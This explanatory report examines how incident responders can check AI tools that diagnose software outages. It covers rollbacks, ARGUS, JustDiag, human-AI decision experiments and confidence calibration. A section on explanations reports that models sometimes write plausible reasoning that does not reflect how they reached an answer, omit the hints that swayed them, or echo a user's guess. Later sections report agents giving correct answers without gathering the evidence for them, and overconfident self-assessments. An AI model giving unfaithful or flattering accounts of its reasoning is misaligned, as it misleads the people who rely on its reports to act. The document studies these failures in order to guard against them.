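Sometimes the quickest check is to undo the suspected change and see what happens. One evening, a colleague told the engineer who built Anthropic's agent that about 44 tests on a new service were not running. Claude found that the tests had disappeared that morning when someone turned on a feature flag (a switch that changes how software behaves without a new release). Claude said the flag was safe to turn off, and the colleague turned it off. Three minutes later, Claude confirmed that the rules for skipping the tests were gone and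 the error rate was back to normal.

Palcuie recommends the same approach when Claude searches recent changes and reports that it has found the root cause. He treats the result as three possible causes. He says that if one of them is easy to roll back, which he calls "a big if", the responder should roll it back and see whether the errors fall.

Three minutes is within the four-minute limit, but a reversible mitigation can be worth trying even when it takes longer, because if it works, it stops the harm as well as checking the suggestion. Ines restored the old retry setting in one minute, and purchases were back to normal about ten minutes later. That is too slow a check under the model, but she could read logs while she waited, and customers could buy books again before she had an explanation.

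The result is weak evidence about the cause if the wrong explanation predicts the same improvement. Adding servers after a cache is lost would probably reduce the errors, because more servers would get through the repeated work faster. The newcomer would then conclude that Claude had been right about capacity, and nobody would look for what had destroyed the cache. If responders undo two changes at once, service may recover without anyone knowing which change had caused the problem. An outage may also end on its own just after a responder has undone something harmless.

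A failed test can also mislead. Suppose Ines had suspected the nightly sales report and stopped it at 03:15. Purchases would have kept failing, because by then the retries alone were enough to keep the payment service overloaded, and she would have wrongly ruled out the report as a cause. Reapplying the retry setting at noon the next day would be no better a test, because nothing would go wrong until the report started again at 03:00.

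## What evidence can a tool show, and what can a responder do with it?

How long a check takes depends partly on what the tool shows with its suggestion. Suppose the bookshop's tool ranks the 02:40 recommendation release first, and Ines wants to know whether to believe it. The tool might show her any of five things.

| What the tool shows | Example for the recommendation release | What Ines can do with it |
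|---|---|---|
| A fluent explanation | "The new release slowed the shop's pages, so checkouts timed out." | Judge whether it sounds plausible |
| A cited log line | A timeout in the recommendation service at 02:58 | Confirm that the line exists and matches the tool's description |
| A link that reruns the query | A search for such timeouts since 02:40 | Change the search, for example to see how common timeouts were before the release |
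| A test that could prove the suggestion wrong | "If the release is the cause, purchases should fail only on servers that have it." | Compare the servers and drop the suggestion if the prediction fails |
| A list of what the tool could not inspect | "Payment database: access denied. Scheduled jobs: not connected." | Look there herself |

The log line is better evidence than the explanation because it comes from the bookshop's own systems that night. But the tool chose it from thousands of lines, and the recommendation service may log the same timeout every night. With the link, Ines can check whether it does by moving the start of the search back to 02:00. Meta's safeguard serves the same purpose by letting responders reproduce a result independently.

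However, rerunning a badly designed query only repeats its misleading result. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent can test a connection on the wrong port, get a real failure, and treat it as a symptom of the incident. An engineer who reran the test would see it fail again, so she has to read the query as well as the result.

A test that could fail is more useful because Ines knows in advance which result would count against the release as the cause. The test also has to distinguish the release from other possible causes. Purchases did begin to fail after the release, but they also began to fail after the retry change, so that timing alone doesn't show which change was responsible.

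Without the list of gaps, Ines might assume that the tool had examined the payment database and found nothing wrong, when in fact the nightly sales report was causing trouble there. The list is not evidence for or against the release.

Some tools also grade their own claims. *GSAR* (2026) describes a judge that labels each claim in a diagnostic report as grounded, ungrounded, contradicted or complementary, and can abstain when there is too little evidence. A report on the recommendation release could contain many grounded claims, such as "the release went out at 02:40", and still have no support for the most important one, that the release caused the failures.

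### Why an explanation may not show how the tool got its answer

A language model can write a plausible explanation that does not describe what produced its answer. Researchers often test for this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with various hints. Anyone can download these models, and they write out their reasoning before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged its influence 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. These rates are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

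For hints that exploited a model's tendency to agree with the user, the rate was 53.9%. Incident channels contain many such hints. If a colleague has already written "it must be the new release", the tool may name the release for that reason and then cite the timeouts as its reason.

Responders may also see only the final answer. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) cites more direct evidence from Anthropic, which traced the computations inside an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In some cases the model generated plausible reasoning to support an answer instead of reporting the computation that produced it. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reports that models also sometimes correct a mistake internally but leave it in the written reasoning, so an answer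 may be right even if its explanation contains an error.

Most of this evidence comes from quiz questions, which a model can often answer without writing out its reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research suggesting that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. Diagnosing an incident from dozens of queries probably depends more on written reasoning than answering a quiz question does. The software around an agent can also record which queries the agent ran and what they returned, so a responder does not have to rely on the model's account of them.

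Such a record may show that the agent never made the decisive check. Wang and colleagues recorded the state of two demonstration systems during 754 failures and let agents investigate the recordings. GPT-5, a model from 2025, named the right component and fault in 68% of cases on each system. But it gave between two-fifths and half of those correct answers without collecting the evidence needed to confirm them (33.1% of all cases on one system and 29.4% on the other).

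The researchers examined 100 such runs from three models. In 73, the agent found a revealing error message but stopped without tracing it to its source. In 22, it lacked the evidence to tell possible causes apart and guessed. In the other five, it had confirmed the cause, but in a way the benchmark did not count.

In one case, a login service could not reach its database. The agent found that connections to port 34001 were failing and correctly identified the port setting as the cause, but it never looked up the port the database used, 3306. A responder who knew this step was missing could have completed the diagnosis with one lookup.

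Better software around the model narrows this gap. With the same model, GLM-5.1, Codex collected complete evidence in 83% of cases on the first system and 81% on the second, compared with 68% and 38% for a simple agent. Codex also used more computation.

Agents also make mistakes about how a fault spread. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, cite OpenRCA 2.0 results in which agents found a correct service 76.0% of the time but followed a verified path from cause to symptom only 61.5% of the time. In their own analysis of 5,000 investigations, wrong diagnoses came from overlooking or misreading evidence and from drawing conclusions without any. Their add-on to counter these mistakes raised the accuracy of the first answer by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points in every configuration they tested. Making a tool check its evidence can improve the answer as well as the report.

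### ARGUS: live data and a minimum of evidence

*ARGUS*, published in August 2026, describes a tool that researchers in Gothenburg worked on with an unnamed company. The tool investigates alerts from Kubernetes, software that runs a company's programs across many machines, and posts its report as a reply to the alert in the team's chat channel.

When an alert arrives, the software gathers any relevant runbooks (written instructions for handling an alert), similar past incidents and background notes. It gives these to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which then queries live data, including logs, metrics and the state of the affected programs. The tool has read-only credentials, so it cannot change anything, whatever the model writes. The model is instructed to cite a numbered item of evidence for every factual claim, list any signals it could not retrieve, and write "Unknown" instead of guessing.

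The software runs a separate check when the model submits its report. For a program that keeps crashing, the model must have retrieved the program's state and logs. For a storage alert, it must have retrieved the storage state and at least one metric or log. If something is missing, the software rejects the report, tells the model what is missing, and lets it continue. This check ensures that the model has looked at the right kinds of data, but not that the data support its conclusion. An investigation can also end without passing the check, for instance when the model uses up its query allowance, and the report then includes the reason.

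The software calculates the report's confidence label from the share of live queries that succeeded and how many of the three kinds of background material (runbooks, past incidents and notes) it found.

| Live queries that succeeded | No background material | One kind | Two or three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Very Low | Low | Low |
| Under 60% | Low | Medium | Medium |
| 60% or more, but not all | Medium | High | High |
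| All | High | High | Very High |

The researchers chose fixed rules because a prototype had the model generate its own confidence rating, and the results varied between runs of the same case. The rules are consistent, but they mostly measure access to data. A matching runbook can raise the label even though it contains no information about the current incident, and a failed query lowers it even when the failure makes no difference to the diagnosis. In one test, the tool had already established the cause of a storage problem when it tried a query it had no permission to run. That failure would lower the label from Very High to High.

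The researchers injected ten faults into a test system and ran the tool once on each. Of its 82 live queries, 75 succeeded and seven failed because the tool lacked permissions or credentials. In eight of the ten runs, it retrieved every kind of evidence the researchers had listed beforehand. Three faults set off the same alert for different reasons, and the tool told them apart.

*ARGUS* reports that the tool named the correct root cause in all ten cases, but the paper's own scores are less favourable. Two raters judged whether each diagnosis named the specific fault, whether evidence supported it, and whether an engineer could carry out the proposed fixes as written. An on-call engineer at the company settled disagreements and also lowered some scores the raters had agreed on.

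| Question | Fully met | Partially met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the diagnosis name the specific fault? | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Does the evidence support it? | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Could an engineer carry out the fixes as written? | 7 | 1 | 2 |

In one of the two partly correct cases, the tool named the program that was crashing but missed a reference to a configuration file.

Under the published rules, both partly correct diagnoses would get the label Very High, because every query succeeded and all three kinds of background material were available. The three cases with failed queries would get High, though their diagnoses were fully correct. Ten cases are too few to show that the label is misleading in general. The researchers conclude that the tool is limited mainly by which data it can reach, but wider access would not necessarily have helped in the two partly correct cases, because the tool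 had already retrieved all the expected evidence.

### What six engineers thought of it

The researchers then showed some of these reports to six engineers at the company, whose experience ranged from three months to about 18 years. The interviews measured trust but not reliance. The engineers may also have judged the tool more kindly because it came from their own company.

All six used the diagnosis to form their first hypothesis but questioned the recommended fixes. One said they would fully trust the tool if it left the fixes out, because "it would only be telling me what is happening, not what to do".

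However, a diagnosis can be incomplete without the responder being able to tell. One engineer described a real incident in which the tool correctly reported that Kubernetes could not download a program's image, the packaged copy it needs to start the program. An automatic clean-up rule at Amazon's cloud service had deleted the image, and the tool had no connection to that service. The tool's report lists failed queries but not unconnected systems, so the engineer could not have seen from it that anything was missing.

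Four of the six found the format too dense to use under stress. They asked for a summary of one or two sentences at the top, clearer highlighting or links to the relevant data, and less repetition. The section on the tool's coverage comes last, and the chat program hides it until the reader clicks, so a responder in a hurry may never see which queries failed.

Two engineers found the confidence label useful, while three ignored it under stress or considered it harmful. One warned that showing high confidence too early could "guide the team into the wrong direction". Several suggested that gaps in the evidence should be able to lower the label, but nothing should raise it beyond what the evidence supports. *ARGUS* attributes the split to different expectations, as the label describes the quality of the evidence but the sceptics wanted to know whether the diagnosis was right.

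The engineers estimated that the tool saved 20 to 30 minutes on an unfamiliar messaging system, but only two to five minutes on routine problems. Engineers working on unfamiliar systems may therefore save the most time but also be the least able to notice the tool's mistakes.

### Checking a fix is different from checking a cause

Existing records may be enough to test a diagnosis, because it is a claim about something that has already happened, whereas a fix is a prediction about what will happen if someone acts. In one of the ARGUS tests, the tool got full marks for correctly diagnosing that a requested version of an image did not exist. It got no marks for its recommended fix, which was a command that searches Amazon's image store, when the image came from a different store, Docker Hub.

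Ines can check whether the retry setting caused the bookshop's outage by counting retries before and after 02:55, but she can't judge from the count whether it is safe to restore the old setting. She also needs to know what the old value was, whether other services use the same setting, and whether checkout has to restart before the change takes effect. She should also know how to reverse the change and how soon to expect purchases to recover if it works. A tool could help by showing the current value, the exact edit it proposes, and the command that undoes it.

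Just as a fix can work after a wrong diagnosis, a correct diagnosis may come with a fix that makes things worse.

The engineers may have been much more suspicious of the fixes than the scores would justify because a wrong fix can delete data, while a wrong diagnosis wastes time. Eight diagnoses and seven sets of fixes got full marks, although only fixes failed outright. The raters judged only whether an engineer could carry out the fixes as written, so their scores do not measure how many would have ended the incident.

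### Reporting the alternatives as well

A responder who sees only the top-ranked diagnosis cannot tell how close the second was. *JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) describes a tool that reports alternatives and remaining uncertainty along with its diagnosis.

JustDiag starts with two to four hypotheses and breaks each into claims that evidence could support or contradict. Specialist agents, such as one for storage and one for networks, assess the claims. Each assessment is "supports", "contradicts" or "insufficient", with a confidence between 0 and 1. The software multiplies this confidence by 1.5 for a high-priority claim, 1 for a medium one and 0.75 for a low one. A hypothesis's score is its total support minus its total contradiction.

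For the recommendation release, suppose one agent supports with 0.9 confidence the medium-priority claim that the release came before the failures. Another agent contradicts with 0.8 confidence the high-priority claim that only servers with the release are failing. The score is 0.9 − (0.8 × 1.5) = −0.3, so the release would rank below any hypothesis with a positive score.

The score is not a probability, and it can rise when agents assess the same claim repeatedly. In one published case, a single claim contributed 23.85 points. One assessment can add at most 1.5, so the agents must have assessed that claim at least 16 times. Those assessments are not independent evidence, because they all rely on the same graph.

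JustDiag finishes by marking the case as resolved, provisionally resolved, in need of more evidence, or stalled. Its report includes the best hypothesis, the alternatives, any conflicting findings, any missing evidence, and suggested next checks.

Bi and colleagues tested JustDiag on 66 real incidents from a very large data centre. GPT-5.4, a language model, scored the results using engineers' written accounts as the reference. Compared with the same system without these mechanisms, JustDiag raised the average diagnosis score from 51.0 to 57.7 and the average score for the supporting record from 44.0 to 50.5. It also took longer, averaging 457 seconds instead of 316. The record score rewards the handling of alternatives and contradictions, which the researchers designed JustDiag to report. No responders took part, so the test does not show whether anyone could use the reports during an incident.

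In a smaller trial on ten incidents, the researchers removed the mechanism that links findings to evidence. A responder would need those links to check a diagnosis. The score for the record fell from 53.8 to 35.4, but the judge's score for the diagnosis fell only from 53.6 to 49.1.

Two published cases show how far a responder can rely on the final status. In the first, a sudden flood of connections overwhelmed a machine and caused storage problems as a side effect. The version without the new mechanisms named the disk as the cause and marked the case as resolved. JustDiag favoured the flood, which matches the engineers' account, but marked the case as stalled because one more check was needed to rule out the nearest alternative. The full record has 139 items and 164 links, too many to read during an outage, so a responder would depend on the summary.

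In the second case, JustDiag gave heavy writing to disk as the cause, found no important conflicts, and marked the case as resolved. The engineers attributed the problem to a burst of incoming traffic, which JustDiag had not listed. Its two alternatives were heavy processor use and swapping memory to disk. According to the engineers, the traffic drove up processor use and probably caused the swapping too, so a responder who checked both alternatives would have been looking at effects of the real cause.

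## Does showing evidence lead people to better decisions?

The evidence a tool shows can help a responder spot a wrong suggestion, or it can make that suggestion more convincing. Suppose the bookshop's tool wrongly identifies the recommendation release as the cause and shows Ines the timeout from 02:58. She may notice that the timeout comes from a server that never received the release, and reject the suggestion. Or she may take the timeout as proof because it is real and recent, and roll the release back.

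Showing evidence has improved people's decisions in some experiments and not in others, but almost none of these experiments studied people handling an outage. Participants typically answer a series of questions with advice from an AI that is sometimes wrong. Some see only the advice, while others also see an explanation or evidence, and the researchers compare how often each group accepts the wrong advice.

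### Explanations that persuade without proving anything

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks. In two of them, workers judged whether a beer or book review was positive or negative. The third used logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The researchers picked questions on which the AI was about as accurate as a person, so that each had a chance to correct the other's mistakes.

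Everyone who had help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For most of the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had influenced the AI most. For the logic questions, it was a one- or two-sentence argument for the AI's answer. When that answer was wrong, one of the researchers wrote an equally polished argument for it.

On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words reached 88%. Explanations made no reliable difference to overall accuracy on any of the tasks. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more inclined to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains when it was right and the losses when it was wrong roughly cancelled out.

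Book reviews were an exception, because explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5% on the questions the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot those mistakes unaided and relied on the AI less after seeing a few obvious ones. Participants also learned the correct answer after every question, whereas a responder may wait days for an incident review.

The researchers also showed people the case for the AI's second choice whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI's low-confidence answers less often, but their final answers were no more accurate. After rejecting a wrong answer, they still had to find the right one.

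In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023), who had both worked on the review experiments, suggest why such results occur. They argue that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. In one of their examples, an AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects. The sentence is genuine, but the review ends by calling the film terrible, so the highlight doesn't settle whether the review is positive. In another example, the AI is asked where Albert Einstein was born and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that says Ulm, which is enough to verify the answer.

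A log line showing that the card network rejected an expired certificate nearly settles what caused the incident, but a routine timeout is weaker evidence, more like the praise for the special effects.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In 21 of them, people with an AI and its explanations did not outperform the better of the AI alone and people alone. In three, they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The remaining five are successes, and they are also the only five in which Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed verification. The match is striking, but they made this judgement about studies whose results were already known, and they could easily have classified a borderline case in the way that fit the pattern.

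### When checking takes less effort than solving

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, directly tested a similar idea by varying how hard it was to check an answer. In five studies, 731 online workers looked for which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about the same as people working without help. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

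In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the drawn route made no reliable difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In mazes of 50 by 50, it reduced overreliance, and people were also more accurate. The researchers attribute this to people weighing the effort of checking against the effort of solving the maze themselves and the risk of simply trusting the AI. Following the AI's line saves a long search in a large maze but is hardly easier than finding the way out of a small one.

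The form of the explanation also mattered. Some participants got the route as written directions ("left, up, right"), which contain the same information as a drawn route but have to be traced through the maze step by step. They accepted wrong exits about as often as people who got no explanation. In the most obvious version, the drawn route turned blue after it went through a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw this version. In a study of 114 people, overreliance was also lower when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

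For Ines, a paragraph about rising retries would be like the written directions, and a graph of retries with a mark at 02:55 would be closer to the drawn route. The comparison is limited because Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately used perfect explanations, so a careful participant could catch every wrong answer by looking for a route that crossed a wall. A wrong diagnosis may have no such visible flaw. For instance, Claude's mistaken claim about growing demand matched the graph.

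A different maze puzzle is closer to diagnosis. The maze has three exits, all reachable, and the task is to pick the one with the shortest route. A line drawn to one exit shows that it can be reached, but not that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld conjecture that the line would not help and that people would need to see the shortest route to each exit, but they did not test this.

Ines has a similar problem. The timing fits both the recommendation release and the retry change, so she needs evidence that distinguishes between them. This may also be why showing the case for a second answer helped so little in the review experiments. Highlighting both the praise and the criticism in a mixed review gives readers an argument for each answer without helping them decide which is right.

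If an explanation only needs to help people verify an answer, it doesn't have to describe how the tool reached that answer. Even if a model had named the retry setting only because a colleague suggested it, Ines could use the number of retries to check the answer. Fok and Weld make this claim only for single decisions. They accept that explanations that describe the model's reasoning may help people learn over time what the model is good at.

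### Evidence, explanations and stated certainty

In most of these experiments, the AI or the researchers had prepared the support. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) also let people read the documents behind the AI's answer. They asked 208 online workers to assess eight claims, including one that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two supporting documents on the same screen, and had five minutes to choose between using the verdict and doing more research.

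The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups, all of which saw the verdict and how certain the system was. One group also read an explanation of the verdict that drew on the documents, and another read an explanation of why the system was more or less certain.

| What participants saw | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong | Opened both documents for every claim |
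|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| With an explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| With an explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The three groups did not differ reliably in how often they used the AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong, so the explanations had no measurable effect on overreliance. But the explanations did lead people to read less. Participants with an explanation more often read only one document or none.

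The experiment did not test whether access to evidence improves decisions, because all three groups could open the documents. Without a group that couldn't, there is no way to tell how many wrong verdicts people caught because of them. Participants said they had used the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. The explanation came second at 51.8%, and the certainty figure was used in 31.0%. Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence allowed participants to evaluate the AI successfully, which is plausible, and several participants described using the evidence this way.

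Participants relied more often on verdicts with a higher stated certainty. They used 62.6% of the verdicts with a certainty above 50% and 46.5% of those with a lower certainty. However, the high-certainty and low-certainty verdicts were about different claims, four in each group, so other differences between the claims may explain part of the gap.

Nearly two-thirds of the participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Warren and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies in which 10–28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. They suggest that people opened more documents because they were on the same screen, but people may also have taken fact-checking more seriously than the question-answering tasks in those studies. If they are right about the screen, a tired responder will check more when a tool displays the result of a query than when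 it links to another program.

The evidence can also make the AI's answer redundant. In early trial sessions without a time limit, people often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then introduced the five-minute limit and asked participants whether to use the AI's verdict instead of whether the claim was true. Even so, participants turned down more than a quarter of the correct verdicts. They faced no penalty for choosing more research, whereas during an outage that choice would leave customers waiting.

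In the experiment closest to incident response, *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four styles of explanation for an AI's recommendations on security alerts. The participants were twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students with a background in IT security. Each participant sorted 16 simulated alerts, four with each style, into real threats, harmless anomalies and false positives.

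| Style | What participants saw | Correct | Seconds taken | Workload (0–100) | Reported trust (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Bars and colour scales | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Rationale | Two or three sentences of reasoning | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| Counterfactual | What would have changed the recommendation, such as a source address with no record of attacks | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 |
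| Hybrid | A confidence bar, with a rationale on request | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 |

The hybrid and counterfactual styles led to reliably more correct decisions than the other two, and the difference between those two could be due to chance. Rajhans recommends showing something brief first and letting analysts ask for more. The engineers who found the ARGUS reports too dense wanted something similar.

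The study has serious gaps as a test of whether explanations help people catch errors. It had no group without explanations and none without the AI. Rajhans does not report how many recommendations were wrong, or how people did on the wrong ones. If most recommendations were right, an explanation style could have raised accuracy just by making people accept more of them, as explanations did for beer reviews.

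The paper's other measures don't resolve this. Its "trust calibration" score comes from a questionnaire about how much people trusted the system, so a higher score means more trust, not better-placed trust. Participants changed their first judgement most often with the hybrid style, in 23% of cases. The paper describes these changes as justified, but its definition counts any change made after reading the explanation, including a change from right to wrong. Each accuracy figure is also based on only 96 decisions, and the best and worst styles differ by about 17 correct decisions.

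### Is a person with an AI better than either alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to examine the common assumption that a person and an AI working together will outperform either one alone. To compare different tasks, it expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

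On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse, by 0.23, than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The average combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination outperformed both, beating the person alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One experiment in the collection used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks, and two of those tasks illustrate the difference.

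| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had little basis for overruling the AI, and their corrections introduced more errors than they fixed.

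Neither explanations nor confidence displays made a reliable difference in the 2024 analysis. The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), drawing on 420 mostly newer papers. They again found that people with an AI beat people alone, by 0.53, but fell short of whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. This time, however, the gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations.

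That finding supports explanations less than it appears to. Someone who accepted every AI answer about the hotel reviews would have improved from 55% to 73% without checking anything, so an explanation that only persuades people can also make them do better than they would alone. To show that explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones, people working with the AI would also have to beat the AI alone, and the researchers report no link between explanations and that result. They describe the finding as exploratory. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

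Which of these two cases applies to an outage probably depends on the responder and the service. An engineer who knows the payment service well may resemble the people who could identify birds, while a newcomer may resemble those who could not detect fake reviews. Companies rarely publish the figures needed to check this.

Which comparison is useful also depends on what the tool is allowed to do. A read-only tool can't end an outage alone, so the useful comparison is between responders with the tool and responders without it, and on average the tool helps. The comparison with the AI alone becomes important once a company considers letting the tool act without approval.

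The 2026 analysis also found that combinations of a person and an AI did better, relative both to people alone and to the better of the two alone, when each handled different parts of the task. This finding is also exploratory, but it suggests a design in which the tool counts the failures on each group of servers and Ines decides what the counts mean.

### What changes in an outage

The bookshop could apply this to its tool by showing, beside each suspected change, one comparison that would look different if the change had not caused the incident. For the release, the tool would compare failure rates on servers with and without it. For the retry setting, it would compare the number of retries per purchase before and after 02:55. The figures would appear in the report itself, where Ines could read them within seconds.

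The support for these choices is uneven. The maze studies are good evidence that easier checks reduce overreliance, at least when a check reliably exposes a wrong answer. The case for putting the evidence on the same screen depends on comparing results from different studies. The argument for covering every alternative still needs to be tested.

Solving a maze also requires no expertise, and the whole maze is visible. To interpret a failure rate, Ines has to know that only one server in ten received the release and that the shop sends customers to all the servers at random. Someone who doesn't know this may learn nothing from the same two numbers. The tool may also lack the decisive data, for example because the payment database denies it access, and then even an expert can't complete the comparison.

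The effect of time pressure is harder to predict from these experiments. In the maze study, people checked more when the stakes were higher, which suggests that responders will check carefully when an outage is expensive. But a participant who spent an extra minute on a maze lost only that minute, whereas higher stakes in an outage make both wrong answers and time spent checking more harmful. The fact-checking study had a five-minute limit, about as long as a responder might allow for one candidate, but every participant had the same limit, so the study can't show how time pressure affected them.

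Experiments also tend to count every accepted wrong answer as overreliance. Fok and Weld object that this judges a decision by its outcome, and would instead ask whether the person had good reason to expect the AI to do better. Their objection is especially relevant in an outage, where acting on a suggestion can also test it. If Ines restores the old retry setting without examining the logs and purchases keep failing, she has accepted a wrong answer, but she has also ruled out a likely cause in one minute with a change she can easily reverse.

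## How can a tool tell that its own answer is doubtful?

In the fact-checking experiment, people used the AI's verdicts more often when it stated a higher certainty. If responders behave the same way, a high confidence score will make them more likely to act on a wrong diagnosis. Suppose the bookshop's tool names the recommendation release as the cause and adds "90% confident". Ines can use that number only if she knows how often the tool's answers have been right when it reported 90%.

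### Calibration in ten answers

A tool's confidence scores are calibrated if they match the share of its answers that are right. For example, 90% of the answers that a calibrated tool gives with 90% confidence are right. Researchers usually measure the mismatch with expected calibration error. To calculate it, they sort the answers into ranges of confidence, called bins, and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers.

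Suppose the bookshop compares its tool's last ten diagnoses with the incident reviews.

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right answers | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 6 | 90% | 3 | 50% | 0.40 |
| Under 50% | 4 | 20% | 1 | 25% | 0.05 |

The expected calibration error is (0.6 × 0.40) + (0.4 × 0.05) = 0.26, where zero would be perfect. The result depends on the choice of bins. With all ten answers in one bin, the average confidence is 62% and 40% of the answers are right, so the error falls to 0.22. It falls because the slight underconfidence in the lower bin cancels some of the overconfidence in the upper one.

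The tool would have scored a perfect zero for calibration on these ten answers by giving each of them 40%. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a constant score can be perfectly calibrated without any information about which answers are more likely to be right. Ines would see 40% beside every diagnosis and couldn't tell whether tonight's was more doubtful than usual. The badly calibrated scores in the table are more useful to her, because high-scoring answers were right twice as often as low-scoring ones. The bookshop could also recalibrate those scores by displaying 50% in place of 90% and 25% in place of 20%.

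Another measure, AUROC, describes how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The ten answers form 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in nine pairs and ties in twelve, so the AUROC is 15/24, or about 0.63. Giving every answer the same score would result in an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing.

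### Scores from the model itself

Meta ranked code changes by the probability its model gave to each answer. This probability is calculated from the probabilities of the answer's tokens (words or parts of words), so it depends on the wording. If the model divides its probability between "the retry setting" and "checkout retries too often", each answer looks doubtful although both give the same diagnosis. Long answers also tend to get lower probabilities than short ones. Lin and colleagues describe methods that group answers by meaning or adjust for length. Neither adjustment helps if the logs lack the line needed for the diagnosis, since the model can still give a high probability to an answer based on incomplete data.

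A simpler method is to ask the model how confident it is. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested this with current models on a question-answering test. In one condition, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with at least 90% confidence. Its confidence in these averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. With the evidence buried, it gave 118 answers in the same range, and 81.4% were right. Both answers with 60–79% confidence were wrong, as were two of the three at 80–89%, so low confidence was a useful warning. But 22 wrong answers had at least 90% confidence. Claude Fable 5's confidence ratings varied more widely.

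### Asking again, or asking another model

A tool can also investigate the same incident several times and report how often the runs agree. Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of a diagnosis tool at Westermo, a Swedish maker of network equipment, in *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*. They ran each version 30 times on each of two failed software tests, and measured consistency as the share of reports in the largest group with similar conclusions. They warn that this measures stability, not correctness, because a tool can reach the same wrong conclusion every time.

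Repeated runs can agree on a wrong answer. For example, Claude tends to attribute a lost cache to growing demand, and repeated runs would probably agree on that wrong cause. Disagreement is more informative, because if ten runs divide equally among five causes and only one cause is true, at most two runs can be right.

A tool can also have a second model, or a second copy of the same one, judge its answer. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this on 100 programming tasks. One agent wrote a fix, and another running the same model inspected it and estimated the chance that it was correct.

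| Model | Average estimate | Fixes that worked | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

For the GPT model, recalibration reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. It did not change the order of the estimates, which was hardly better than chance. A company that looked only at the calibration error would see an excellent score but still have almost no idea which fixes to distrust.

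Kaddour and colleagues also told the judge to look for bugs before giving its estimate. In one case, the ordinary judge gave a small, plausible fix an 85% chance of working, but the fix failed. The bug-hunting judge gave it 25%, having found that another part of the program would still leave out the missing field. Across all the tasks, the instruction raised Claude's AUROC to 0.64 and Gemini's to 0.57, though neither gain was statistically reliable. With GPT, it lowered the estimates for good and bad fixes by about the same amount.

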